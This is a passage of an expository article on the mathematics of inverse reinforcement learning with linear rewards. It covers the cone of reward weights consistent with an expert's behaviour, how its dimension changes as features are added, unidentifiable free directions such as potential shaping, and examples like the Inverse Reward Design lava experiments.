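# How the set of linear rewards consistent with observed behaviour changes as the number of reward features grows

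## Linear rewards and the weights that explain a behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a program steering a car chooses a sequence of actions and receives numerical rewards. Ordinarily, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates the behaviour and the algorithm looks for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell gave this problem its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they also described a persistent difficulty, which is that one behaviour usually has many explanations. A driver who stays in the slow lane may care about safety or fuel, or may just dislike overtaking.

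Much of the theory simplifies the problem by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, so only the k weights are unknown. The weights that explain a behaviour then form a set in k-dimensional space, and one can study its shape and how it changes as k grows. Designers face a trade-off when choosing features, because a reward cannot express anything its features leave out, but each extra feature adds a weight to infer from the demonstrations.

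### From rewards to feature expectations

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, and probabilities for moving to each next state that depend only on the current state and action. A starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.35 now. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

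Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the linear version that most later work follows. A feature map φ turns each state into k numbers between 0 and 1. In their driving example the features record such things as whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. The reward is then

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s),

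where the weight vector w says how much each feature counts. Features may also depend on the action, and nothing below changes if they do.

A reward that is linear in its features can still be nonlinear in the state, because each feature can be any function of the state. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still relies on Ng and Russell's case for linear rewards, which is partly that they keep the computation feasible and partly that the features can represent the nonlinearity. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward is not exactly linear in the features, the resulting loss in their method's performance is at most proportional to the largest gap between the true reward and the linear form.

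What the assumption buys is a very simple formula for the return. Substitute the linear reward into the definition, and note that the weights depend neither on time nor on chance, so that they come out of both the sum and the expectation:

return of π = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w · φ(s_t)] = w · E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w · μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects. For a given weight vector, a policy's return depends only on these k numbers, so two policies with equal feature expectations earn the same return under every weight vector, even if they visibly behave differently.

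*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) includes an example that illustrates the formula. An agent in a corridor of five cells must step left or right at every move. Each cell has its own feature, so k = 5, and the weights from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (before rescaling). The best policy is to head right and then move back and forth between the last two cells. If the agent starts in the middle cell and γ = 0.9, its feature expectations under this policy are about (0, 0, 1, 4.74, 4.26), and its return is 0.5 × 4.74 + 1 × 4.26, or about 6.63. The mirror-image policy, which heads left, has a return of about −6.63.

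The feature expectations that policies can reach form a convex set. If an agent flips a biased coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout, its feature expectations are the matching weighted average of the two policies' own. The set also has flat sides and finitely many corners, which follows from the shape of the set of occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, show that a list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, at every state, the visits equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the visits that flow into it. These constraints are linear, so the occupancy measures form a polytope. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the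 same polytope as the convex hull of the points belonging to deterministic policies, inside a flat space of dimension |S|(|A| − 1).

Each feature expectation is a weighted sum of occupancies, with the feature's values as the weights. The map from occupancy measures to feature expectations is therefore linear, and it sends the occupancy polytope to the feature polytope, which has k coordinates. Syed and colleagues also proved that every coin-flip mixture has an equivalent ordinary policy, so mixing adds no points to the feature polytope. They point out that in the extreme case where each state-action pair has its own indicator feature, k = |S||A| and the feature polytope is the whole occupancy polytope. The features then carry no prior knowledge about which policies are better.

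### The inverse problem and its trivial solutions

Ng and Russell start from an MDP without its reward and a policy they assume is optimal, and they characterise the set of all rewards that make the policy optimal. With linear rewards, this means finding every w such that w · μ(expert) ≥ w · μ(π) for all policies π, so each policy gives one linear inequality on w.

The weight vector w = 0 passes all of these tests. It gives every policy a return of zero, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so no number of demonstrations can rule it out. Multiplying w by a positive number multiplies every return by that number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged (a negative number would reverse the ranking). Behaviour can therefore determine at most the direction of w, which takes k − 1 numbers to specify when there are k features. Ng and Russell called the abundance of solutions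 degeneracy, and suggested preferring a reward that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives as widely as possible. This heuristic helps choose a reward from the set but doesn't make the set smaller.

Later authors usually fix the scale by convention, and the conventions are not interchangeable. Haug and colleagues give w length one, which excludes the zero vector and keeps every direction. Syed and colleagues use non-negative weights that sum to one, which also assumes that the sign of every feature is known. Adding the negative of each feature removes that assumption but can double the number of features. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, normalise the reward itself, so that its values over all state-action pairs are non-negative and sum to one. This excludes the zero reward but allows a constant reward,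 under which all policies are also equally good.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with observing as early as 1998 that the reward cannot be identified even from perfect information about optimal behaviour, so this ambiguity is not due to noisy or scarce data. Researchers have since responded in two ways.

Feature matching aims to match the expert's return without finding the weights. If a policy's feature expectations lie within distance ε of the expert's, then its return differs from the expert's by at most ε under every weight vector of length one or less, including the true one. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for such a policy in rounds. Each round picks the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the pool. The algorithm stops once the margin has fallen to ε, at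 which point some mixture of the pooled policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. The weights are used only to find these policies, and Abbeel and Ng state that their method need not recover the true ones. The expert need not be optimal either, but the guarantee does depend on having the right features. In the corridor, a learner that sees only the middle cell's feature can match the expert perfectly on that feature and still move back and forth between the two worst cells.

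The feasible-set formulation keeps every reward that explains the behaviour and leaves the choice among them for later. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an inverse problem as an MDP without a reward, paired with an expert's policy, and call a reward feasible if the expert could not gain by deviating in any state at any step. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, require only that the expert's return from the starting distribution be the highest possible. This requirement leaves out states that the expert never reaches and fits the formula w · μ(π) directly. They also show that when the set is restricted to rewards linear in given features, it can collapse to the zero reward alone. This happens when, at every step, no hyperplane separates the features of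 the actions the expert takes from those of the actions it passes over. Any nonzero linear reward that made the expert optimal would belong to the set, so a collapse means that the chosen features cannot explain the behaviour. The whole set is worth keeping because rewards that agree on the observed behaviour may make different policies optimal in a new setting, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

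### Three small environments

We can compute these sets by hand in three toy environments. In each, the agent makes a single choice, receives the features of the option it chose, and stops. Discounting therefore has no effect, and a policy assigns a probability to each option.

Environment A has two routes, which collect different vectors of k feature totals, p and q. The feature polytope is the line segment between p and q, whatever the value of k. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an instance with k = 2, in which the top route collects (100, 70) and the bottom route collects (90, 90). The expert takes the top route, and a learner required to do at least as well as the expert on each feature must take it too. Huang and colleagues allow the expert to fall up to 25 short of the optimum, so a reward that counts only the second feature is also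 consistent with the expert's choice. A learner that guards against the worst consistent reward then takes the bottom route, which yields 90 whichever feature the reward counts.

Environment B has k routes, and route j collects one unit of feature j and nothing else, so its return is w_j. If an agent takes the routes with probabilities p₁, …, p_k, those probabilities are its feature expectations. The feature polytope is therefore the simplex of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to one.

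Environment C has k switches, which the agent sets all at once and independently of each other. Switch j adds one unit of feature j if it is on and nothing otherwise. With k = 3 and only the first and last switches on, the feature expectations are (1, 0, 1) and the return is w₁ + w₃. The feature polytope is the cube of vectors whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. At k = 20, there are 2 deterministic policies in A, 20 in B and 1,048,576 in C.

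### Four meanings of "how large"

The size of the set of consistent weights can mean at least four things, which need not all change in the same way as k grows.

One property of the set is its dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving the set. In three-dimensional weight space, a flat sheet has dimension two and a solid wedge has dimension three, no matter how wide the sheet is or how thin the wedge is.

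Another count is the number of free directions, which are changes of weights that alter the return of every policy in the environment by the same amount. The corridor has two independent free directions. The agent has to move at every step, so it alternates between odd-numbered and even-numbered cells. With γ = 0.9 and a start in the middle cell, the discounted visits to cells 1, 3 and 5 total about 5.26 under every policy, and those to cells 2 and 4 total about 4.74. Adding 1 to the weights of the three odd cells therefore adds about 5.26 to every policy's return, adding 1 to the weights of the two even cells adds about 4.74, and neither change affects any comparison between policies. Free directions depend on the environment and not on the expert, so watching longer cannot remove them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the corresponding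 limit for experts who randomise, taking better actions more often than worse ones: demonstrations from one fixed MDP identify the reward only up to a subspace specific to that MDP. An environment with no free directions can still have a solid wedge of consistent weights, so the two counts need separate treatment.

The share is the fraction of directions in weight space that remain consistent. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it to gauge how much a human observer learns from a robot's demonstration. The observer starts by considering every point on the sphere of unit-length weights equally likely. Each comparison between the demonstration and an alternative rules out part of the sphere, and the remaining area measures the observer's uncertainty. In an example with three features, one demonstration leaves only a sliver. That sliver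 still has full dimension, since any set of lower dimension has a share of zero. The share also treats all directions as equally plausible at first, which a designer who knows that collisions are bad would not accept.

The number of demonstrations needed to narrow the set depends on what is demonstrated. Repeated trajectories of one policy in one environment improve the estimate of the expert's feature expectations. For feature matching, Abbeel and Ng proved that it is enough for the number of trajectories to grow slightly faster than the number of features, k. Once those expectations are known exactly, further repetition adds nothing; only demonstrations in new situations can narrow the set further. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) examined 200 randomly sampled gridworld layouts and found that the set of weights consistent with all the optimal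 demonstrations in a layout was sometimes a thin wedge and sometimes far larger. The paper attributes this variation to the feature differences possible in each layout, not to the amount of feedback.

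## The cone of consistent weights and its dimension

Suppose we know the expert's policy exactly, and with it the expert's feature expectations, μ_E. As before, each policy π gives one inequality on the weights:

w · (μ_E − μ(π)) ≥ 0.

The weight vectors that satisfy one such inequality fill a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. There are infinitely many policies, but we only need the inequalities for the corners of the feature polytope, because every other point is a weighted average of corners. An expert who does at least as well as each corner also does at least as well as any average of them. The set of consistent weights is therefore the intersection of finitely many of these half-spaces. Such a set is a convex cone, meaning it contains the sum of any two of its members and every non-negative multiple of each.

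This set is the normal cone of the polytope at μ_E. It contains the directions in which no point of the polytope lies further out than μ_E. If the polytope is a square, the normal cone is a quarter of the plane at a corner, a single ray pointing straight out at the middle of a side, and only the zero vector at an interior point.

Kim and colleagues describe the same object in terms of rewards rather than weights. A reward makes the expert optimal exactly when it lies in the normal cone of the occupancy polytope at the expert's occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that restricting rewards to a class intersects the feasible set with that class. Rewards linear in k given features form a subspace, so choosing the features means taking a slice of the cone of all consistent rewards.

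### One deviation at a time

Listing the corners is rarely practical. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 4^100 deterministic policies, or about 10^60. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell avoided this by considering an expert who changes one action in one state and then returns to the original policy.

Take rewards that depend only on the state, and let P hold the transition probabilities under the expert's policy. The expert's values satisfy V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R. Replacing the expert's action in state s with action a changes only where the agent goes next. The change brings no gain if

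(P(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γP)⁻¹ R ≥ 0,

where P(s) and P_a(s) list the next-state probabilities under the expert's action and under a. By Bellman's optimality principle, a policy that no single change can improve in any state is optimal. That leaves |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities to check, or 300 in the environment with 100 states.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) writes these conditions in terms of feature weights. For each state and action, it computes the feature expectations of taking that action and following the expert afterwards. Under consistent weights, the expert's action must score at least as high as every alternative in the same state. The paper's example is a grid of six white or grey cells, so k = 2, with an exit in the top left corner. The expert avoids the grey cell when starting from the top right. The half-spaces intersect in a wedge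 of weights where both colours have negative reward and grey's is negative enough to make the expert's route optimal.

Ng and Russell's conditions can be stricter than those defining the normal cone, because they also apply in states the expert never reaches. For example, suppose an agent can either stop at once and collect feature 1, or walk to a second state and choose there between feature 2 and feature 3. The expert stops at once, and its policy prescribes feature 2 in the second state. Stopping earns the highest return if w₁ ≥ γw₂ and w₁ ≥ γw₃, whereas Ng and Russell's conditions are w₁ ≥ γw₂ and w₂ ≥ w₃. Their conditions exclude the weights (1, 0, 1), even though stopping is the best plan from the start under those weights. The two descriptions agree whenever the expert has a positive probability of reaching every state.

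### A value function as an auxiliary variable

There is also a way to confirm that the expert is optimal without comparing policies at all. Suppose we can find a number v(s) for each state such that, for every state and action,

v(s) ≥ w · φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Then v(s) is an upper bound on any policy's return from s. If the average of v over the starting distribution also equals the expert's return, w · μ_E, no policy can do better than the expert. Conversely, whenever the expert is optimal, the optimal value function satisfies both conditions.

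Kim and colleagues use this description, which follows from linear programming duality, for their feasible set. An earlier version appears in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, by Kim, Zhang and colleagues. With linear rewards, the unknowns are the k weights and the |S| values, subject to |S||A| inequalities and one equation. Eliminating the values gives the cone of consistent weights. In environment B, where the agent picks one of k routes and route j has reward w_j, there is one decision and so one value v. If the expert always takes route 1, the conditions are v ≥ w_j for every j and v = w₁. Eliminating v leaves w₁ ≥ w_j for every j, which is the condition for route 1 to be optimal.

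A standard solver can search this larger set directly. The description also adapts easily to experts who fall short of the optimum by up to ε. Kim and colleagues replace the equation with an inequality that lets the starting average of v exceed the expert's return by up to ε.

We can also read off what a consistent reward looks like. Multiply each inequality by the expert's discounted visits to that state and action, and add them all up. The total slack comes to the starting average of v minus the expert's return, which is zero. No single slack is negative, so the slack must be zero wherever the expert actually goes. Every consistent reward therefore has the form

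r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) − c(s, a),

where c is never negative and is zero for every state-action pair the expert uses. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this as part of a more general theorem, which also covers safety constraints and experts who value randomness for its own sake. The terms in v change every policy's return by the same amount, so they are free directions. What is left to explain the behaviour is c, a set of penalties on things the expert never does.

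### Counting the dimensions

The dimension of the cone depends on where the expert's point lies in the polytope. A face of a polytope is the set of points that are best under some weight vector. Corners are faces of dimension 0, edges are faces of dimension 1, and the whole polytope is also a face because every point is best under w = 0. Each point lies in the relative interior of exactly one face, meaning that it is on the face but not on the face's own boundary. If the expert's point lies in the relative interior of a face of dimension f, the cone of consistent weights has dimension k − f.

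To see why the dimension cannot be larger, let u be any direction along the face. The expert's point is not on the boundary of the face, so we can move a little way along u or −u and stay inside the polytope. Neither move can raise the return, so w · u = 0. The face has f independent directions, and each one reduces the dimension available to the weights by one.

The dimension cannot be smaller than k − f either. Some weight vector makes the points of the face strictly better than every corner outside it. If that vector changes slightly in any direction perpendicular to the face, all points of the face still tie, and because there are only finitely many other corners, a small enough change leaves them all strictly worse. The cone therefore extends in all k − f independent perpendicular directions. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (2026)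 derives the same rule by counting the independent constraints that hold with equality on the face. It also includes a proof that weights in the relative interior of the cone make exactly the points of the face optimal. Weights on the cone's boundary make other points optimal too, and w = 0 makes every point optimal.

Environment B makes a convenient check, since its feature polytope is a simplex with one corner for each route.

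- An expert who always takes route 1 is at a corner, so f = 0 and the rule gives k dimensions. The conditions are w₁ ≥ w_j for every other route. The weights (1, 0, …, 0) meet all of them with room to spare, so we can nudge any of the k weights up or down without leaving the set.
- An expert who takes route 1 with probability 0.7 and route 2 with probability 0.3 is on an edge, so f = 1. An optimal agent mixes two routes only if they pay the same, so w₁ = w₂, and no other weight may be higher. That leaves k − 1 dimensions. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would give exactly the same cone.
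- An expert who mixes all k routes is in the interior of the simplex, which has dimension k − 1. All the weights must be equal, and one dimension is left.

With 20 routes, the three experts leave 20, 19 and 1 dimensions. The last one, raising every weight equally, is a free direction.

The rule also agrees with the penalty form of the reward when every state-action pair has its own indicator feature, which makes k = |S||A|. A deterministic expert is then always at a corner, and the cone has all |S||A| dimensions. Each extra action the expert sometimes takes at a state it visits forces to zero one penalty that could otherwise be positive, which reduces the cone's dimension by one.

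If we add a feature while keeping the environment and the expert fixed, the dimension cannot fall, because every weight vector that was consistent before is still consistent when the new feature has a weight of zero. If the expert was at a corner and stays at one, the dimension rises from k to k + 1. The exception is a feature that distinguishes between options the expert randomises over. Suppose the only two routes have identical values on all k old features and the expert flips a coin between them. If the new feature differs between the routes, its weight must be zero, and the dimension stays at k.

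Methods that measure the cone by its volume can fail when its dimension drops. Brown and Niekum point out this problem in an algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes, which chooses demonstrations for a learner and estimates the remaining volume by sampling random weight vectors. Once the demonstrations include two optimal actions in the same state, the weights must satisfy an equation, so the volume is zero. The algorithm then stops, even though up to k − 1 dimensions of uncertainty may remain.

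The k − f rule depends on the expert being exactly optimal. If the expert may fall short of optimal by up to some ε > 0, any weight vector that makes the expert exactly optimal can move slightly in every direction and remain consistent. Equations such as w₁ = w₂ then only have to hold approximately, so the set regains its full dimension, k.

### When only the zero reward is left

At the other extreme, when f = k, the feature polytope is full-dimensional, the expert's point is in its interior, and the cone contains only w = 0. This can happen even with a deterministic expert if there are too few features.

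Lazzati and colleagues give a small example. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, takes action a or b, and stops. The expert takes a in both states. If the only feature is 1 for action a and 0 for action b, every w ≥ 0 is consistent, because a yields more of the feature than b in both states. If the only feature is instead 1 for action a in state 1 and for action b in state 2, and 0 otherwise, the expert's choice in state 1 requires w ≥ 0 and its choice in state 2 requires w ≤ 0, so only w = 0 is consistent. With the second feature, the polytope of achievable feature expectations is the segment from 0 to 1, and the expert's feature expectation is its midpoint, ½.

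Their general result, Proposition 3.1, is the separation test mentioned earlier. It applies to environments with a fixed number of steps, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features and each step has its own weight vector. The set of consistent weights collapses if, at every step, no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the rejected actions, with each group pooled over all the states the expert may be in.

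That conclusion is too strong as worded. A one-step problem with one feature and two possible starting states gives a counterexample. In one state, the expert's action has feature value 1/3 and the alternative has 0. In the other, the expert's action has 1 and the alternative has 2/3. No threshold separates {1/3, 1} from {0, 2/3}, yet every positive weight makes the expert optimal. Pooling compares actions across states, but an agent only chooses between actions in the same state. The proposition holds if we first subtract, within each state, the features of each rejected action from those of the expert's action. The set then collapses if, at every step, no hyperplane through the origin has all of these differences on one side (or on the hyperplane itself). The differences are 1 and −1 in the example that does collapse, and both are 1/3 in the counterexample.

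Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already put Ng and Russell's conditions in this form. They treat the reward of each state as a separate unknown, but the geometry is the same for k weights. Assuming that none of the difference vectors is zero, the dimension of the set depends on where the origin lies relative to their convex hull. If the origin is outside the hull, some weights make the expert's policy strictly better than every deviation, and the set has full dimension. If the origin is in the interior, only w = 0 is consistent. If it is on the boundary, nonzero solutions exist but always leave the expert tied with some alternative, and the dimension is between 1 and k − 1. Komanduru and Honorio note that this boundary case is fragile, because a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can put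 the origin inside or outside the hull.

The set of consistent weights can also collapse abruptly. Lazzati and colleagues consider a one-step problem with many equally likely states and a single feature that marks action a. An expert who takes a everywhere is consistent with every w ≥ 0. If the expert takes b in just one state, only w = 0 remains. With a million states, that change moves the expert's feature expectation by one millionth, from the end of the segment of achievable values to a point just inside it. This sensitivity is one reason the whole feasible set is hard to estimate from samples.

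Adding features can undo the collapse by giving the polytope new directions in which the expert's point may be extreme. Suppose the two-state example uses both of the features described earlier, with the one that caused the collapse listed first. The difference vectors are now (1, 1) in state 1 and (−1, 1) in state 2, so the consistent weights are those with w₂ at least as large as |w₁|. The polytope is a square standing on one corner, with the expert at the top. Using the first feature alone projects this square onto the horizontal axis, which puts the expert in the middle and gives the cone dimension 0. Adding the second feature raises the dimension to 2.

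The new feature has to add information that the old ones lack. Consider a driver who can travel at 40, 50 or 60 miles per hour and always chooses 50. If the only feature is speed, no nonzero weight explains the choice, because a driver who likes speed would choose 60 and one who dislikes it would choose 40. Adding speed in kilometres per hour makes some nonzero weight vectors consistent, but only those in which the two features cancel, so the reward is still zero at every speed. Adding the square of the speed instead allows rewards that favour 50. With speed measured in hundreds of miles per hour and a weight of −1 on the square, any weight on speed between 0.9 and 1.1 makes 50 the best choice. These rewards peak between 45 and 55 miles per hour.

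With a rich enough set of features, some reward always makes a deterministic expert optimal and some other policies worse, because indicators for every state-action pair put the expert at a corner of the set of achievable feature expectations. Even with these features, an expert who mixes all the available actions in every state has no unused action to penalise, so the only rewards that make it exactly optimal are those under which every policy earns the same return.

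## Weight directions that behaviour cannot reveal

The cone of consistent weights depends on what the expert does, but it always contains the free directions, which change every policy's return by the same amount. In terms of feature expectations, these are the vectors u that satisfy

u · (μ(π) − μ(π′)) = 0 for every pair of policies π and π′.

Sums and multiples of free directions are also free, so the free directions form a subspace. If u is free, every expert's cone contains both u and −u. Conversely, if at least one expert's cone contains both, that expert's return under u is both the highest and the lowest possible, so all policies have the same return under u and u is free.

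Let r be the rank of the differences μ(π) − μ(π′), meaning the largest number of them that are linearly independent. A free direction must be perpendicular to r independent vectors, so the free subspace has dimension k − r. Geometrically, r is the dimension of the feature polytope. An expert on a face of dimension f has a cone of dimension k − f. Of these dimensions, k − r are free and would be there for any expert, while the other r − f depend on what this expert does.

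The three toy environments behave very differently.

- In environment A, the polytope is a line segment, so r = 1 and k − 1 directions are free. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the routes collect (100, 70) and (90, 90), which differ by (10, −20). The free direction is (2, 1), and adding it to the weights adds 270 to the return of both routes.
- In environment B, the polytope is a simplex of dimension k − 1. The only free direction raises the weights of all routes equally.
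- In environment C, the polytope is a cube of dimension k, and no direction is free.

In any environment, adding a feature either raises r by one or adds one free direction. Going from 20 features to 21 adds a free direction in A, because the agent still has only two routes to choose from. It adds none in B or C, where each new feature brings a new route or switch.

### The limit set by states and actions

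With S states and A actions in each state, an occupancy measure has SA entries, which must satisfy one flow equation per state. These S equations are independent. If we multiply the equation for each state s by a number v(s) and add them up, the left-hand sides cancel only if v(s) = γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) for every state and action. The largest |v(s)| is then at most γ times itself, and since γ < 1, every v(s) is zero. The solutions therefore form a flat space of dimension SA − S = S(A − 1).

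The occupancy polytope has this full dimension if every state is reachable. A policy that gives every action a positive probability then has positive occupancy everywhere, so we can move slightly in any direction within the flat space without making any entry negative. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a matching result for any open set of policies, such as all policies close to a given randomising policy.

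The map from occupancies to feature expectations is linear, so it cannot raise the dimension, and r is at most S(A − 1). When k exceeds this limit, at least k − S(A − 1) directions are free. In the earlier environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the limit is 300, so 350 features leave at least 50 directions free. The limit is lower if the features depend only on the state. The discounted visits to all states add up to 1/(1 − γ) under every policy, so r is then at most S − 1, or 99 in this environment.

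We can find r without listing policies. For a policy that reaches every state, we compute the feature expectations of taking each action once and following the policy afterwards. Within each state, we subtract the result for one reference action from the results for the others. The resulting S(A − 1) vectors span the same space as the differences in feature expectations between all policies. Ng and Russell used the same one-action deviations in their inequalities. A weight direction is free if none of these deviations changes the total reward it assigns.

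With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 24 ways to rank them without ties. A reward with a separate value for each state-action pair has four weights, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* finds that such rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 rankings. Because S(A − 1) = 2, the four policies are points in a plane. As we rotate the reward through a full circle, the ranking changes only when two policies tie. Each of the six pairs ties twice, which gives the 12 rankings.

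### Potential shaping

Now give every state-action pair its own indicator feature, so that k = SA. The feature polytope is the occupancy polytope, r = S(A − 1), and exactly S directions are free. They are the terms in v from the general form of a consistent reward, with any number v(s) for each state:

u(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

The expected discounted total of u along a trajectory is the expectation of v(s₀) − γv(s₁) + γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂) + …, where every term after v(s₀) cancels. Adding u to the reward therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, the average of v over the starting distribution. Different choices of v give different vectors u, for the same reason that the flow equations are independent, so these vectors form a subspace of dimension S, which includes every free direction.

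Adding such a term to a reward is called potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) defines it for single transitions as adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state, which corresponds to v = −Φ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the shaping terms as an S-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures. A constant reward is a special case where v is the same in every state.

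With fewer features, a shaping term produces a free direction only if the features can express it. In the corridor of five cells, each feature depends only on the cell, so u cannot depend on which way the agent steps. From cell 2 the agent can step to cell 1 or cell 3, so v must be equal in those two cells. The same argument for cells 3 and 4 gives v(2) = v(4) and v(3) = v(5). That leaves one number to choose for the odd cells and one for the even cells, which gives the two free directions found earlier.

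Features that also depend on the next state have the opposite effect. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow such rewards and argue that they reveal ambiguity that earlier analyses missed. Moving reward from one possible next state to another does not change any policy's expected return, as long as the average reward for the state and action stays the same. With 100 states, 4 actions and an indicator feature for every transition, k = 40,000. The limit on r is still 300, so at least 39,700 directions are free.

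### Where free directions come from

Free directions also arise with only a handful of features. The simplest source is a feature that no policy can change. Suppose a delivery robot has a feature for whether it is raining, and it rains 30% of the time whatever the robot does. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted total of this feature is 3 under every policy, so its weight is free. The weight on a feature for being outdoors in the rain is not free, because the robot can stay inside. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a variable like the weather exogenous.

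Features can also be redundant in combination, even if behaviour affects each one separately. If a map has three types of terrain with an indicator for each, then raising all three weights by 1 adds 10 to every return at γ = 0.9, because the robot is always on one of them. If a fourth feature indicates "dirt or grass", then raising its weight by 1 and lowering the weights on dirt and grass by 1 each leaves the reward of every state unchanged. The old and new weights are two ways of writing the same reward, so the change has no consequences wherever the definition of the fourth feature holds.

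Shaping terms can look like sensible features. Let d be a robot's distance from a charging station, and define progress at each step as d(now) − γd(next), with discount factor γ = 0.9. A robot that starts 3 cells away and heads straight for the station collects discounted progress of 1.2, 0.99 and 0.81, for a total of 3. If it never moves, it collects 0.3 per step before discounting, and the discounted total is also 3. The total is the same whatever the robot does, so its behaviour cannot reveal the weight on progress. Without the γ in the definition, the discounted totals would be 2.71 and 0, and behaviour could constrain the weight.

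A feature may also be missing from the training environment, or occur only in states that no policy can reach. Its total is then zero under every policy. If every state-action pair has its own indicator, the weights on all A indicators for each unreachable state are free.

### Lava and duplicated sensors

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ran early experiments on missing and duplicated features in *Inverse Reward Design*. A designer writes reward weights for a robot that must cross a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The training grid is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test grids also contain 5% lava, which the designer never considered and the true reward penalises. A robot that takes the weights literally may drive through the lava.

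The paper's proposal is to treat the designer's weights as evidence about the true ones. It assumes that designers tend to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. The probability of true weights w is then proportional to the prior probability of w times

exp(β w · μ̃) / Z(w),

where μ̃ is the vector of feature expectations that the designer's weights produce in training, and β measures how good the designer is at the job. The divisor Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the weights the designer might have written. If we add a free direction to w, the exponential and the divisor grow by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The robot learns nothing about that direction and keeps its prior. In particular, it remains uncertain about lava, however skilled the designer.

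In one experiment, the robot had an indicator for lava that was always zero in training. In another, two sensors each supplied three terrain indicators, so k = 6. The sensors always agreed in training, so moving weight from one sensor's indicator to the other's did not change the reward there, and at least three weight directions were free. In the test grids, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The robot sampled weight vectors from its posterior distribution and planned for the worst of them. It avoided lava, and it went to the deceptive cells less often than the literal robot did.

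The harder experiments had no terrain indicators, only 50 features drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The average feature vectors of three training terrains can differ in at most two independent directions, and any other variation comes from noise. The robot again avoided lava when the designer's reward was a linear function of these 50 features. All methods did much worse when the designer's reward used the output of a terrain classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The robot that inferred the true reward relied on plans made in terrain that the classifier had already labelled. Those labels are a non-linear function of the features, so the robot had both to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour and to work out how uncertain that reward was.

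Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst case would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as firmly as it avoids lava. The method also needs a common zero point, because adding a constant to every return under one candidate weight vector can change which candidate counts as the worst, even though it doesn't change which plan is best under that candidate. They compared several zero points and got the best results by setting the reward of the average training features to zero.

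Later work has found similar failures when people compare pairs of behaviours instead of giving demonstrations. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right end of the level during training, so an agent can confuse getting the coin with running right. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that learned rewards predicted held-out preferences accurately on three benchmark tasks but led to poor policies, even with large amounts of data. The factors it studies include distractor features that do not cause the preferences.

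Strictly free weight directions cannot explain poor policies if the agent stays in the environment that produced the comparisons, because changing the weights along them changes no ranking there. A more likely explanation is a direction along which the recorded behaviours differed little but an optimising agent can vary its behaviour a lot.

### Directions that behaviour barely constrains

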